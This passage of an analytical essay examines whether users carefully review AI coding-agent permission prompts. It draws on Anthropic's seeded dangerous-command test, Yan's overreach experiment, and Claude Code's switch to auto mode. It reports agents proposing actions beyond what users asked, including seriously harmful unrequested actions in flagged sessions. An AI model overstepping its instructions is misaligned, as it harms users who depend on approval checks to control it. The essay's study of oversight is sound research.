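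But people also have more reasons to reject a plan. A plan can be safe and still solve the wrong problem, and users normally ask for changes by sending it back. They have little reason to object to a command that lists the files in a folder. The 39% does show that users don't accept everything the agent proposes. To compare how closely they read plans and commands, we would need to know how many of each they should have rejected.

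Many programmers say they pay more attention to riskier requests. Among the 107 people who answered questions about permissions in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6% said they look more closely when the agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If they do, approving other requests quickly is a sensible way to save time.

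### The test with a planted dangerous command

Anthropic tested this with a seeded error. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers to work in a specially built environment. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

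Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, so the wrong-acceptance rate was 86.4%, with a margin of error of about two points. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Habituation could explain the drop, but other causes are possible. Anthropic does not say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. If it came late mainly for testers who had clicked through many prompts quickly, those testers may have been less careful from the start. Tiredness could also play a part. The cause matters because a break would help tired people, while people who have become used to approving may need fewer prompts.

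Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused ordinary commands, so we can't measure how well they distinguished dangerous commands from safe ones. If they refused 3% of ordinary commands, as real users do, then they refused dangerous ones about 11 percentage points more often. But if they refused 13%, they could hardly tell the two apart.

The testers also had little reason to check. They were working on somebody else's code in an artificial environment, where a disaster would not have hurt them, so by the checking rule they should not have spent any time looking for errors. Programmers with their own work at stake may well refuse more often. On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful, and the command was clearly dangerous. Real users might miss subtler dangers more often.

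It is also unclear how much expertise the testers had. Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in the text, but the chart reproduced in Willison (2026), *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, labels them "paid developers". This matters because someone who rarely uses a command line might see nothing wrong with a command that would alarm an experienced programmer.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the test in the announcement that auto mode would become the default, and reported that auto mode had blocked 89% of the same commands. The case for the new default is stronger if people do worse at approving commands. Anthropic chose the setting and what to publish, but its interest is no reason to doubt the count of 143, which the vendor recorded.

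*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found much more resistance in an independent experiment. People without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to approve each action allowed 96 of the 238 actions that overreached, or 40%.

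Several differences could explain why this is less than half of Anthropic's 86%. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, and more than a third of these deserved a refusal, so they had good reason to stay alert. The prompts also involved everyday actions, such as spending money or deleting something, and participants had judged some examples beforehand.

In Yan's experiment, however, fewer prompts did not make people more careful. Participants in another group first set rules for which kinds of action to allow, forbid or ask about. They saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but about 20 percentage points more of the unrequested actions went ahead, mostly because participants approved them when asked. The groups differed in more than the number of prompts, so this doesn't rule out habituation, but it suggests that a company can't assume people will read each prompt more carefully if they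 see fewer.

Even a wrong-acceptance rate of 86% in real work would not by itself prove over-reliance. Suppose approving a dangerous command sets a programmer back eight hours, and a six-second look would always reveal the danger. Checking every request saves time overall if more than one in 4,800 is dangerous. If dangerous requests are rarer than that, a programmer who approves everything unread is acting reasonably, unless some requests could do far greater damage. Someone working on a live customer database should therefore check requests even when a colleague working on a disposable copy doesn't need to.

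Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence about how carefully people approve, because users chose their own setting and may have chosen manual approval for work on important systems, where a mistake does more harm.

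### When the default changes

From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user had chosen another setting. Anthropic later extended this to terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. Usage figures from before and after the change therefore measure different things.

In the February study, users had to turn on automatic approval themselves, so its increased use with experience was at least partly a choice. Now a beginner who changes nothing gets auto mode in the first session. Auto mode also has a second model review the actions, whereas under full automatic approval nobody reviewed them. Counting both as "automatic approval" would produce a sudden jump that doesn't reflect more trust or more complacency.

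The approval rate for the remaining prompts changes too, because most now come from people who chose manual approval. If less cautious users switch to auto mode and stop seeing prompts, the rate falls even though no one has become more careful. Similarly, an acceptance rate can rise when dissatisfied users leave.

Interruptions are also hard to compare. Auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions, so users may have to interrupt to give information they would previously have given in an answer.

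Enterprise customers kept the old default for longer, so Anthropic could measure the default's effect by comparing how usage changed on Enterprise and other plans over the same weeks. Randomly giving some new users the old default would be a better test, because companies on Enterprise plans may differ from other customers in other ways. If 20% of sessions ran in auto mode under the old default and 90% under the new one, the default would determine the setting in about 70% of sessions. In those sessions, the setting would be no evidence of what the user thought of the agent.
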